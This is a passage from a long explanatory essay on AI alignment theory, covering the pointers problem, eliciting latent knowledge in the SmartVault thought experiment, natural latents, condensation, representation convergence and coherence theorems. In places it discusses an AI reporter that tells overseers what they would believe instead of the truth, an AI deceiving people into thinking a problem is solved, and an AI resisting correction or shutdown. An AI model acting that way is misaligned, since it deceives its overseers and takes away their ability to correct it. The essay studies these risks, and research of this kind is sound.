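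Watching what people do reveals even less. A choice depends only on the differences between the options, so it carries no information about how much someone values the happiness of people they will never affect. Wentworth made a more general point in the discussion of the essay. Anyone who knows an agent's beliefs can average the latent variables out of its utility function:

$$u'(e, a) = \sum_{x} P(x \mid e, a)\, u(x)$$

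The new function $u'$ depends only on what the agent has seen, $e$, and what it does, $a$, but it leads to the same behaviour. For the agent with the diamond box, moving the box is worth 0.16 after a glint and −0.45 after no glint. A second agent might not care about diamonds and assign those two numbers directly to moving a box in those cases. Nobody could tell the two agents apart by watching them. But if a helper X-rayed a glinting box and found only broken glass, it should leave the box where it is if it is helping the first agent, and move it if it is helping the second.

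Both of these agents are perfectly rational. Real people make mistakes, so their behaviour has even more possible explanations. Someone who keeps buying ice cream might like it and be good at getting what they like, or hate it and be very bad at avoiding it. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong that even preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem, because a learner can still easily arrive at exactly the opposite of a person's values.

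### Whose beliefs should the AI use?

If the AI plans with the person's model, the utility function has all its inputs, but the predictions may be wrong. The AI's own model predicts better, but the inputs may be missing from that model. Wentworth wants a method for finding matches between the two models. In the discussion of the essay, Wentworth expected such a method to work in most cases, as long as it reported an error rather than a wrong match when no match existed.

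Demski doubts that people should want the closest available translation of their values. Many psychologists think that depression is a group of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single hidden condition behind them. Suppose people couldn't grasp this and wanted an AI to get rid of depression. The AI understands every link between the symptoms but has no variable for depression. It could persuade people that they were cured, which is useless, or adopt their cruder model and give them poor treatment.

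Demski proposes instead asking what people believe about the AI's estimates. A patient may trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed they are better than they can themselves. In the patient's own world model, the psychiatrist's opinion closely follows the truth. An AI could likewise plan with whichever models people believe track the things they care about. The AI's estimate has to match the real value, as people understand it. If it only had to match people's own estimate, the AI could meet that standard by deceiving them.

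On this view, the AI should learn the person's prior beliefs as well as their utility function. If an AI became convinced that the moon is made of blue cheese, the person would be right to distrust its plans even if it had copied their utility function perfectly. Demski argues that nothing is lost by starting from the person's beliefs, because if the person trusts the AI's method of learning, an AI that started from those beliefs would trust that method too. An earlier form of this proposal met strong resistance because actual human beliefs are often terrible, so Demski means the beliefs that people would endorse on reflection.

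Kosoy's review discusses how an AI can do better than a person who already acts almost optimally, if it has the same prior beliefs and goal as that person. Kosoy's answer is that the AI has different sensors and different means of acting, including a computer that lets it consider hypotheses the person can't.

Kosoy also suggests how a utility function could still apply after the person's beliefs change. The person starts with a loose, fixed model that leaves much about the world open, and the utility function $u$ is defined over the states of that model. Every hypothesis the person might adopt is a more detailed version of the loose model, with a map $\iota$ from its states to the loose model's states. The utility of a detailed state $s$ is then $u(\iota(s))$. De Blanc looked for such a map after the ontology had changed, whereas Kosoy attaches one to every hypothesis from the start. The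 drawback is that the person can never adopt a hypothesis that doesn't fit the loose model.

An AI that understands a person's values may also be able to change them into something easier to satisfy. Demski considers having it serve only the values the person has at each moment. The AI would then gain nothing by changing those values, but its goal would change whenever they did. If it instead served the values the person had when it was switched on, its goal would be stable, but it might resist if the person tried to correct it a few years later.

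### Do people need to have a utility function?

A commenter objected that people have no unique set of true values, or even a single model of the world. The commenter compared this to approximating pi with fractions. 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more accurate, but neither is the true approximation, and the better choice depends on the purpose. Similarly, an observer could describe the same person as wanting different things, depending on how the observer divided up the world.

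Wentworth accepted that people probably can't rank every pair of outcomes, but replied that this doesn't change the pointers problem. A set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences, where one outcome is better than another only if every function agrees. Suppose someone's preferences consist of two functions. Both rank a diamond above nothing, but one ranks it above a gold bar and the other ranks it below. This person has no preference between the diamond and the gold bar. Both functions still take diamonds as an input, so a helper would face the pointers problem with each.

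This answers the point about incomplete preferences, but Wentworth's reply to the other part of the objection is weaker. He compares the person to a robot whose builder wrote its utility function. Someone who studied the robot's circuits might attribute one goal to it, and someone who read its code might attribute another, but the builder's phrase "the function I wrote" would still refer to one definite function. A person has no builder to say which description is the intended one, so the comparison assumes part of what the commenter denied.

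The pointers problem can arise without a complete utility function, from a single preference about something a person infers but can't observe, such as the hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is alive and happy.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues regard the pointers problem as essentially the same as ontology identification, and turned it into a question about how to train an AI. In their thought experiment, a building called the SmartVault guards the diamond. The AI and the people both have world models in the form of Bayesian networks, which are causal diagrams with probabilities attached. The AI's network might contain the voltage on a particular wire, while the people's contains a robber.

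The reporter that answers questions about the diamond could be a direct translator, which uses the AI's network to fill in the people's network, or a human simulator, which fills it in as a person would after seeing the video. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that a thief will swap the diamond for a fake. The swap won't be visible on camera, so a person who saw the video would be 95% sure that the diamond was safe. If someone asks how likely the diamond is to be safe, the direct translator answers 1% and the human simulator answers 95%.

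Christiano and colleagues want a training method that produces the direct translator however the AI happens to think. They search for one by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where it would fail. These are some of the rounds:

| Proposal | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| One person runs the vault, tries to fool the others, and labels the video | The operator knows about tricks that an observer would miss | The reporter imitates an ideal human investigator, who would miss a trick based on physics that people don't know |
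| AI assistants speed up human science | People would understand more of what the AI does | Training an AI finds patterns more cheaply than science can explain them |
| People adopt whichever world model predicts best | They would share the AI's knowledge | The best model has no variable for diamonds, so they can't use it to label the video |
| Training penalises slow reporters | The translator can reuse the AI's own reasoning | The AI's model is so large that imitating a person is quicker than translating |
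| Training penalises reporters that wait for the predicted video | The translator can answer as soon as the AI has predicted a theft | A thief rigs the camera before stealing anything, which settles what people will believe before it settles what is true |
| Training penalises answers that are inconsistent across situations | The simulator treats each situation separately | The reporter learns to tell a consistent false story |

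One example, detailed enough to write as computer code, is set in a universe that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The AI keeps track of individual cells. People can see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they infer a few kinds of object from the way these totals change. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The simulator needs only the people's rules for how objects behave, and the length of these rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, a training method that favours simple reporters could therefore produce the simulator.

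A case like this can show that a training method doesn't always work, but not that it would fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues expect any real AI to reason in a much messier way than a Bayesian network. They defend the simplification by arguing that the messiness is unlikely to make honest reporting easier, so a method that fails for a Bayesian network can't be relied on for a real AI. They did not prove that the problem has no solution, and in 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance of solving it even for the worst case.

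Christiano and colleagues also say that they can't specify in general what the translator's functions should do, or why such functions should exist. They rely on examples with an obvious right answer, such as a stolen diamond, and set aside those without one. For instance, an AI might explain influenza by viruses while people explain it by miasma, or bad air. If ten guests caught the virus at a party, they would like the reporter to say that there was miasma, because something real causes the pattern that people use the word to explain. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, they would like it to say that there was none. But they consider this a philosophical question and wouldn't count a wrong answer against a training method.

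One proposal is that an AI might serve human values that nobody has translated into its world model by answering plain questions. People could use the answers to judge the next 24 hours, checking for example that they would be fed and that nobody would interfere with their brains. They would then choose which possible future version of themselves should make the next decision. That version would choose a successor in the same way, and wiser successors could eventually decide what the distant future should be like. The AI would have to translate "fed" and "alive" but not "a good future". The proposal assumes that an AI can keep people safe fairly easily in the meantime, and even then small errors at each step could add up.

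### Where the problem stands

Language models have made the distinction between the two reporters more practical. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to truth. The paper proposes training a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, labelling each judgement with its evaluator's quality, and then asking the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The model might learn that the ideal evaluator knows the truth, or it might learn to imitate a very careful person, who could still miss a trick that nobody understands, as in the first round of the SmartVault game. The internal evidence has a similar weakness. Christiano and colleagues warned that a search inside a network for "there is a diamond" might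 instead find "a person thinks there is a diamond".

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned to explaining how neural networks produce their outputs. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the example of a diamond in a vault and considers how to distinguish an AI's prediction that the diamond will stay there from a prediction that it will only appear to. A camera normally shows a diamond because there is one in front of it. If researchers understood what inside the AI caused its ordinary predictions, they might notice when a new prediction had a different cause, even if they couldn't find a variable that represented the diamond.

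One of the centre's researchers described its theoretical progress in 2025 as the fastest since at least 2022. The centre has developed ways to estimate the results of certain random calculations by analysing them, with an accuracy that competes with running them on random samples. These are mathematical test problems, still far removed from the vault problem. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC theorist explains why they became sceptical of the whole approach after working there for more than a year.

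Christiano returned to lead the centre in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he says its plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He estimates a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the plan is going to fail, the researchers may well know within six to twelve months. He still believes such explanations would let developers train an AI on the causes of what a camera shows instead of the picture, but the centre has spent little time on that step recently because it can't yet find the explanations.

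## When can a concept be translated from one world model to another?

Christiano and colleagues could not say in general why an AI's world model should contain anything that corresponds to a person's concept of a diamond. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine had given a reason to doubt it in the 1970s, when he pointed out that two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have completely different internal parts.

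Neural networks can differ in a similar way. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) study networks that represent each input as a point and each possible answer as an arrow. The further a point lies in the direction of an arrow, the more probability the network gives that answer. Suppose one network sorts pictures into ten kinds and puts dogs next to cats, far from lorries. A second network swaps dogs and lorries, moving both the pictures and the arrows. If the arrows are long enough, both networks give the right answer nearly all the probability for every picture, and they differ only in how they divide the rest. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the difference between the networks' probabilities can be arbitrarily small even though no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. They also found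 dissimilar representations in real networks that classified a standard set of photographs about equally well.

### Alice, Bob and the bicycle

Identical predictions are therefore not enough for translation. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask what else is needed. They imagine two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who each model the same two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values, but may explain those values with different latent variables.

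Each agent's latent $\Lambda$ has to account for the whole connection between the observables. Once the agent knows the value of the latent, seeing one patch tells it nothing more about the other:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\, P(x_2 \mid \lambda)$$

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers, whichever latent Bob might be using.

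Whether she can have it depends on a further condition, redundancy. A latent is redundant if each observable alone reveals it, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. The colour of the bicycle is redundant if every patch shows some of the paint. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

### The proof

The main theorem is that any latent that mediates between the observables determines every latent that is redundant across them. Suppose Bob's latent mediates between the two patches, and let $p$ be the probability that the bicycle is red given any particular value of his latent. Mediation makes the patches independent given that value, so the probability that the first patch shows red paint and the second doesn't is $p(1-p)$. But the patches always show the same colour, so this probability must be 0, which means $p$ is either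 0 or 1. Bob's latent therefore settles the colour of the bicycle.

Alice therefore has her guarantee if her latent is natural. A natural latent is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so his determines hers however strange his model is.

Alice can have the guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob could use the first observable, $X_1$, as his latent. It mediates, because someone who already knows $X_1$ can't learn anything more about it from $X_2$. If the guarantee covers this case, $X_1$ determines Alice's latent. Bob could also use $X_2$, so $X_2$ determines her latent too. Her latent is therefore redundant, and it already had to mediate, so it is natural.

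If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other. If only Alice's is natural, the translation may work in only one direction. For example, Bob's latent might include every scratch on the frame as well as the colour, and Alice couldn't recover the scratches from hers. De Blanc looked for a map between two models he already had, whereas this theorem gives conditions under which a map must exist, even for models nobody has seen.

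### Two batches of coin flips

Real observables seldom meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version that allows for errors. They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. The result of a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. If $\Lambda$ mediates with an error of at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$, and each of the two observables leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about $\Lambda'$, then

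$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

The left side is the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ that remains, on average, for someone who knows $\Lambda$.

In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches of flips are the observables, the bias is $\Lambda$ and the median of the first batch is $\Lambda'$.

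The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is 0. The first batch determines its own median exactly. The second batch nearly always has the same median, and leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. This figure is small because a thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is only substantially uncertain if the bias is within about 0.03 of a half. That has a probability of about 0.06, and the uncertainty in those cases is close to one bit, so the average is roughly 0.06 bits.

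The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the median, compared with one bit before Carol flipped the coin. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

The median is redundant, but it isn't a natural latent. "Mostly heads" could mean 510 heads or 990, so the two batches remain correlated for someone who knows only the median. The bias is much closer to being a natural latent, because either batch gives nearly the same estimate of it and the batches are independent once it is known.

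A natural latent can disappear if the agents divide up the same data differently. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if the observables always agree about something and are independent once its value is known. Suppose the two observables are single flips instead of batches. They match two times out of three, so they are correlated, but all four combinations of heads and tails are possible. The only function of the first flip that always equals some function of the second is therefore a constant, and knowing a constant doesn't make the flips independent.

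### Temperature

Wentworth and Lorell's most intuitive example is a gas that has settled to an even temperature in a sealed container. Measuring any small chunk of the gas gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant across the chunks. Because the particles move chaotically, once you know the temperature, you can infer almost nothing about the details of one chunk from those of another some distance away. Temperature should therefore be approximately a natural latent, though they offer this as an intuition and don't calculate the errors.

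This bears on de Blanc's agent, which wanted to keep a region at a certain temperature and then adopted quantum physics. If its new theory made the same predictions as the old one about two separated chunks of gas, and had latents that explained all the connection between the chunks, those latents would have to determine the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the conditions to check whether a concept is likely to carry over to theories nobody has thought of yet.

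### What the guarantee leaves out

The things people value may have no natural latent. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a 2026 essay by a researcher who was learning the theory, calls natural latents "finicky" to find because the requirements are strict. For example, the customer who paid to send a plaque into space may never observe anything that reveals whether it is aboard. The redundancy condition then fails for the customer's observations, so the theorem guarantees nothing about this concept, even though the concept is clear.

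Alice and Bob also have to agree on the probabilities of the two observables and on where one observable ends and the other begins, but they can disagree about everything else. This condition is easy to meet for chunks of gas, but people often want an AI's help precisely because it predicts better than they do, which means it assigns different probabilities. The agents may also have observed different things. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that latents belong to a particular environment, and that language models have mostly observed text that people wrote.

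Even if a translation exists, someone has to find it. The theorem shows that Bob's latent determines Alice's, but it doesn't specify which of the millions of numbers in Bob's world model make up that latent, or how long the calculation would take. A direct translator for the SmartVault might therefore exist and still be harder to learn than a human simulator.

Sharing a concept also doesn't give an agent a reason to care about what it refers to. A paperclip maximiser could have a latent for human happiness that exactly matched a person's, and use it only to predict what people would do to protect their paperclips. Some researchers hope to deal with this problem separately. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an overview of the field, describes a plan to find the part of an AI that works like a utility function and replace it with one that refers to the user's values, using concepts the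 AI already has. The plan requires the AI to have such a part.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, whereas a world model contains many concepts, some broader than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) deals with systems of concepts. In a review titled *Condensation* (2025), Abram Demski explains it with an information desk whose clerks keep their answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The only aim is to minimise the amount of text the clerk fetches. It therefore helps to keep a separate notebook on differential equations, with tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics, so that the clerk doesn't fetch the same material twice when a visitor asks about both.

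Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026) gives an example small enough to calculate. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and three words are then chosen from that topic. Each word is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Recording the topic takes one bit, and so does recording each word once the topic is known.

| Where the notebooks record the topic | Bits fetched for words 1 and 2 | Bits fetched for words 2 and 3 |
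|---|---|---|
| Separately with each word | 4 | 4 |
| With word 1, and once for words 2 and 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Once for all three words | 3 | 3 |

Any two of the words contain three bits of information, so 3 is the minimum for any system. A condensation is perfect if it reaches the minimum for every set of questions, as the last row does. The topic in this example is also a natural latent, because it can be determined from any one word and the words are independent once it is known.

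Eisenstat proved that two nearly perfect condensations of the same data must have latents that approximately correspond. The correspondence is between groups, each consisting of a latent and all the broader ones that cover the same data. If both condensations are perfect, each group determines its counterpart in the other condensation. Gillen and Chiang show in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026) that any natural latent can be turned into a simple condensation, and that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

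Condensation has some of the same limits. Demski notes in *Condensation and relevance* (2026) that both theories are meant to show that agents who already agree about a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, will also share more abstract concepts. Demski's review adds that some data has no condensation that is even approximately perfect, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. Demski also finds the rule about fetching every tagged notebook artificial, although the results depend on it.

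In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat asks for less artificial examples than existing ones like the set of biased dice whose rolls an observer sees only as sums of pairs. Eisenstat also expects some concepts to correspond less neatly. Two models of a random walk, a path that goes up or down by chance at each step, might summarise it by its position at different moments, so that each latent variable in one model would correspond to a few in the other. If human concepts are like this, an AI might have to combine several of its variables to recover one of ours.

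Kirchner used the condensation score to compare methods of extracting concepts from small language models. A sparse autoencoder, which extracts features that are usually inactive, did best on the openings of children's stories. An older statistical method did best when the shared concept was a choice among fifty words. These tests show that the score can be used to distinguish good methods from bad ones on simple data. Kirchner says they don't test the agreement theorem, because they don't check whether two high-scoring sets of concepts match.

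### Do separately trained networks converge?

Wentworth and Lorell believe that concepts usually converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word might refer to. Wentworth and Lorell also cite the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text.

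One of the main tests used 1,024 pictures with captions. An image network finds the ten pictures it represents as most similar to a given one, and a language network does the same with the captions. The score is the proportion of these neighbours that the two networks share. More capable language models tended to score higher.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some other measures of similarity had given misleading results. Larger networks can look more alike by chance, partly because they have more layers to search for a good match. They estimated this effect by shuffling the captions, and corrected the scores of 204 pairs of networks. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one popular measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours.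 They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

The agreement may extend beyond close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) linked all 1,024 items in each network by the shortest set of connections that joined them. The networks shared far more of these links than chance would predict, and larger networks generally shared more. When the lengths of the links also had to match fairly closely, less than 6% of the agreement remained.

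A more serious objection is that 1,024 pictures are too few. If a collection contains only two cars, any competent network will make them neighbours. In a larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour in an image network might be a car in the same pose, while in a language network it might be a caption that names the same model of car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the proportion of shared neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. This is still hundreds of times the rate expected by chance, but agreement between two image networks, or between two language networks, persisted as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language networks share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. You and colleagues' later study used the original 1,024 items, so it doesn't answer this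 objection.

Results from other kinds of data are also mixed. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports that researchers could match representations learned separately from different people's brain scans without being told which scans corresponded. *DuoJEPA* (2026) reports that, after two networks for satellite images were trained jointly, rotating one network's representations matched them to the right partners in the other about 70% of the time. Matching was much less accurate when the networks were trained separately, though still better than chance.

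None of these studies tests for natural latents. They compare whole arrangements of concepts, while Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns one variable at a time. Two networks could arrange gemstones differently and still each have a variable that picks out diamonds. Broad agreement also wouldn't be enough for a diamond maximiser, because a network could pick out exactly the same gemstones as a jeweller and still classify moissanite as diamond.

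### Balls, dogs and chairs

The theory has had few tests on the concepts that matter most for AI safety. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), which shares its author with *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, criticises Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly using gases, dogs, trees and biased coins as examples and rarely discussing friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It also argues that they are not rigorous enough in connecting the mathematics to their examples.

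The essay proposes a list of concepts for testing each new piece of theory, much as programmers run a standard set of tests on new software. The list includes balls in general and one particular ball, oranges, a container of gas, dogs in general and one particular dog, monogamy, and consciousness. The author plans to work through these in later essays and expects the list to be too short.

A commenter suggested adding "chair". Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats have little in common physically, and the commenter worried that they are alike only in that one person can sit on them. An agent that never sat down, and had no interest in people who did, might have little reason to group them together. But it would probably need the concept to predict what people do in a room, so whether the concept can be translated may depend on which observables the agents share.

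Another commenter proposed "honesty", pointing out that an ant trap deceives ants but few people would call its owner dishonest. The commenter suggested that honesty might apply only between agents that communicate as rough equals. If so, a much more capable AI could have exactly the same concept of honesty as humans and still conclude that it doesn't apply to its dealings with people.

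## Do theorems show that capable agents must have this structure?

The theorems about translation assume that Alice and Bob are already Bayesian agents with latent variables. A machine that is trained rather than designed might have no such structure. Many writers on AI safety have nevertheless expected capable machines to behave like expected-utility maximisers, because of theorems about preferences from the 1940s. More recent theorems concern world models, and in particular whether an agent could succeed at many tasks without learning how its environment works.

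### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. They proved that the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

| Axiom | What it requires | Example |
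|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | It can compare a diamond with an old photograph album |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | If a diamond is at least as good as a ruby, and a ruby as glass, a diamond is at least as good as glass |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, preserves the preference between them | An agent that prefers a diamond to a ruby also prefers a 10% chance of a diamond to a 10% chance of a ruby |
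| Continuity | If X is better than Y and Y than Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | A nearly certain diamond, with a slight risk of glass, is better than a ruby, and a very unlikely diamond is worse |

The utility function assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. Suppose the best is a diamond, the worst is a piece of glass, and the agent is indifferent between a ruby and a 0.6 chance of a diamond with a 0.4 chance of glass. The ruby's utility is then 0.6. An even chance of a ruby or glass is as good as a 0.3 chance of a diamond and a 0.7 chance of glass, because the agent can swap the ruby for the gamble it considers equally good. Every lottery reduces in this way to some chance of a diamond, with glass otherwise, and the agent prefers whichever lottery gives it the highest chance of a diamond.

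The 0.6 describes the agent's preferences. The agent doesn't need to store this number or multiply it by anything, and one that looked up its choices in a long list prepared by somebody else could satisfy all four axioms. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that until the early twentieth century, utility was widely understood as a psychological quantity, often pleasure minus pain. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran describes the modern orthodoxy, which treats preferences as fundamental and derives utility from them. He also develops an alternative. A paperclip maximiser with a utility function written into its program would satisfy the axioms, but so would many other designs.

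### Pumping money out of a trader

The theorem doesn't explain why a machine would satisfy the axioms. The usual argument is that others could exploit an agent that violated them. Suppose a trader prefers a diamond to a ruby, a ruby to an emerald, and an emerald to a diamond, and will pay £1 for any swap it prefers. It starts with a diamond and £100. A dealer sells it an emerald for the diamond and £1, then a ruby for the emerald and £1, then the original diamond for the ruby and £1. The trader now has the diamond and £97. If its preferences never change, it will have an emerald and no money after 100 swaps.

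Philosophers call this a money pump. Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 that any agent without such vulnerabilities must maximise expected utility. Others applied the argument to advanced AI. They reasoned that a sufficiently capable machine would avoid throwing away things it valued, so it would maximise expected utility, and would therefore probably seek resources and resist shutdown.

### Thornley's criticism

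Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem supports the first step. Writers often cite "coherence theorems", but he says none of them shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing a strategy that is worse by its own standards.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences that satisfy the four axioms have a utility function | It has nothing to do with exploitation |
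| Savage's theorem | Preferences that satisfy another set of axioms determine the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities | It has nothing to do with exploitation |
| Dutch book arguments | A bookmaker can guarantee a profit from an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability | They restrict beliefs but not preferences |
| Complete class theorem | If no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none, the policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities | It assumes that preferences are complete and transitive |

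The argument's main weakness is its assumption of completeness, which says that an agent given two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent may have to choose even when it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Thornley calls this a preferential gap and distinguishes it from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever one somebody adds a dollar to. An agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when somebody adds a dollar to the egg. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, and no single utility function can represent them.

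The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such an agent. The agent could have the egg and a dollar, but it takes the album instead because it doesn't prefer either. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, again without a preference, and ends up a dollar worse off. But its preferences never required it to make both swaps. Thornley's agent also follows a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having turned down the egg and a dollar, it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. He argues that this rule protects the agent from every money pump of this type and never makes it act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers it will receive.

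Another philosopher, Johan Gustafsson, has published money pumps for all four axioms. His arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they don't apply to Thornley's agent either.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Thornley's essay with a small theorem. Suppose an agent can name a price for moving between any two situations, and no loop of trades costs it money overall. Then if it would pay to move from one situation to a second, and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to move from the third back to the first. Shah considered this a perfectly good coherence theorem, and thought Thornley had reached the opposite conclusion by defining the term oddly. Thornley answered that the theorem rules out circular preferences but doesn't imply that the agent has a utility function. They agreed that completeness is an assumption,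 which Shah's theorem makes by giving the agent a price for every trade. Another reader objected that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and should have considered other ways to build a money pump.

Thornley's agent refutes the claim that only expected-utility maximisers can avoid exploitation, but it doesn't show that trained machines will have preferential gaps. The rule also has a drawback: the agent must remember what it has turned down. It would trade the album for the plain egg if nobody had offered it the extra dollar earlier.

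### A utility function for any behaviour

Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* makes a different objection, which applies even if a machine does maximise expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises it. Whatever an agent has done, some utility function rates that exact history above every other. A robot that twitches in a corner all day maximises a function that gives 1 to this sequence of twitches and 0 to anything else. The trader who lost £100 likewise maximises a function that gives 1 to making those hundred swaps. Since every possible behaviour maximises some utility function, a machine can maximise one without pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense. Shah thinks there are plausible arguments that advanced AI will have goals, but that they must rest on something other than the coherence theorems.

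*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning as technically sound, but holds that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also argues against Shah. Her view is easiest to defend for an agent that already cares about outcomes. If the trader wants gems and money, discovering the loop gives it a reason to change one of its three preferences, but no reason to start valuing the loop. Her view is harder to defend for the robot that twitches, because it has nothing to correct.

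The objection also works only if utility can depend on every detail of the history. Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) looks for what coherence does require in a particularly simple setting, starting with a computer program's stored results, which have to be consistent with one another. Restricting what utility can depend on makes it easier to find behaviour that doesn't fit. Suppose a robot's utility depends only on which gem is in the vault at closing time. A diamond and a ruby are always available, but the robot puts in the diamond if it arrives by the left-hand corridor and the ruby if it arrives by the right-hand one. Unless it is indifferent between the gems, no such utility function explains both choices. The claim that a machine maximises utility therefore becomes informative once we specify what the utility depends on. For a diamond maximiser that is the amount of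 diamond, so almost any idle behaviour would be evidence against the claim.

### Values without a complete description of the world

If utility doesn't depend on every detail of the history, it must depend on a less complete description. Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* goes further and argues against defining utility over complete physical descriptions of the universe. Such a function has to define everything the agent cares about in terms of basic physics. If the agent values beauty, for example, the function must include a way to identify beauty from a description of quarks.

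Demski prefers an approach due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which values attach to propositions, such as "there is a diamond in the box". If $X$ and $Y$ can't both be true, and at least one of them has a probability above 0, the value of "$X$ or $Y$" is an average weighted by their probabilities:

$$U(X \lor Y) = \frac{P(X)\,U(X) + P(Y)\,U(Y)}{P(X) + P(Y)}$$

Suppose the box holds a diamond with probability 0.3 or moissanite with probability 0.2, and the agent values the diamond at 10 and the moissanite at 2. The value of "there is a diamond or moissanite in the box" is then (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 2)/0.5 = 6.8. The agent can divide "diamond" further, perhaps into a natural diamond with probability 0.1 and a synthetic one with probability 0.2. If it values these at 16 and 7, the average is (0.1 × 16 + 0.2 × 7)/0.3 = 10, as before.

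In the physical view, the agent assigns utilities to complete worlds first and then averages them. The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms instead assume that every proposition can be divided further, and the values of broad and narrow propositions only have to be consistent with each other. An agent that doesn't know what lies beneath quarks can therefore still value diamonds. If it discovers a deeper level, the averaging rule constrains its new values no more than Savage's rule for small worlds did. The agent also has to work out how likely a diamond is given various facts about the new particles, because the rule doesn't provide those probabilities.

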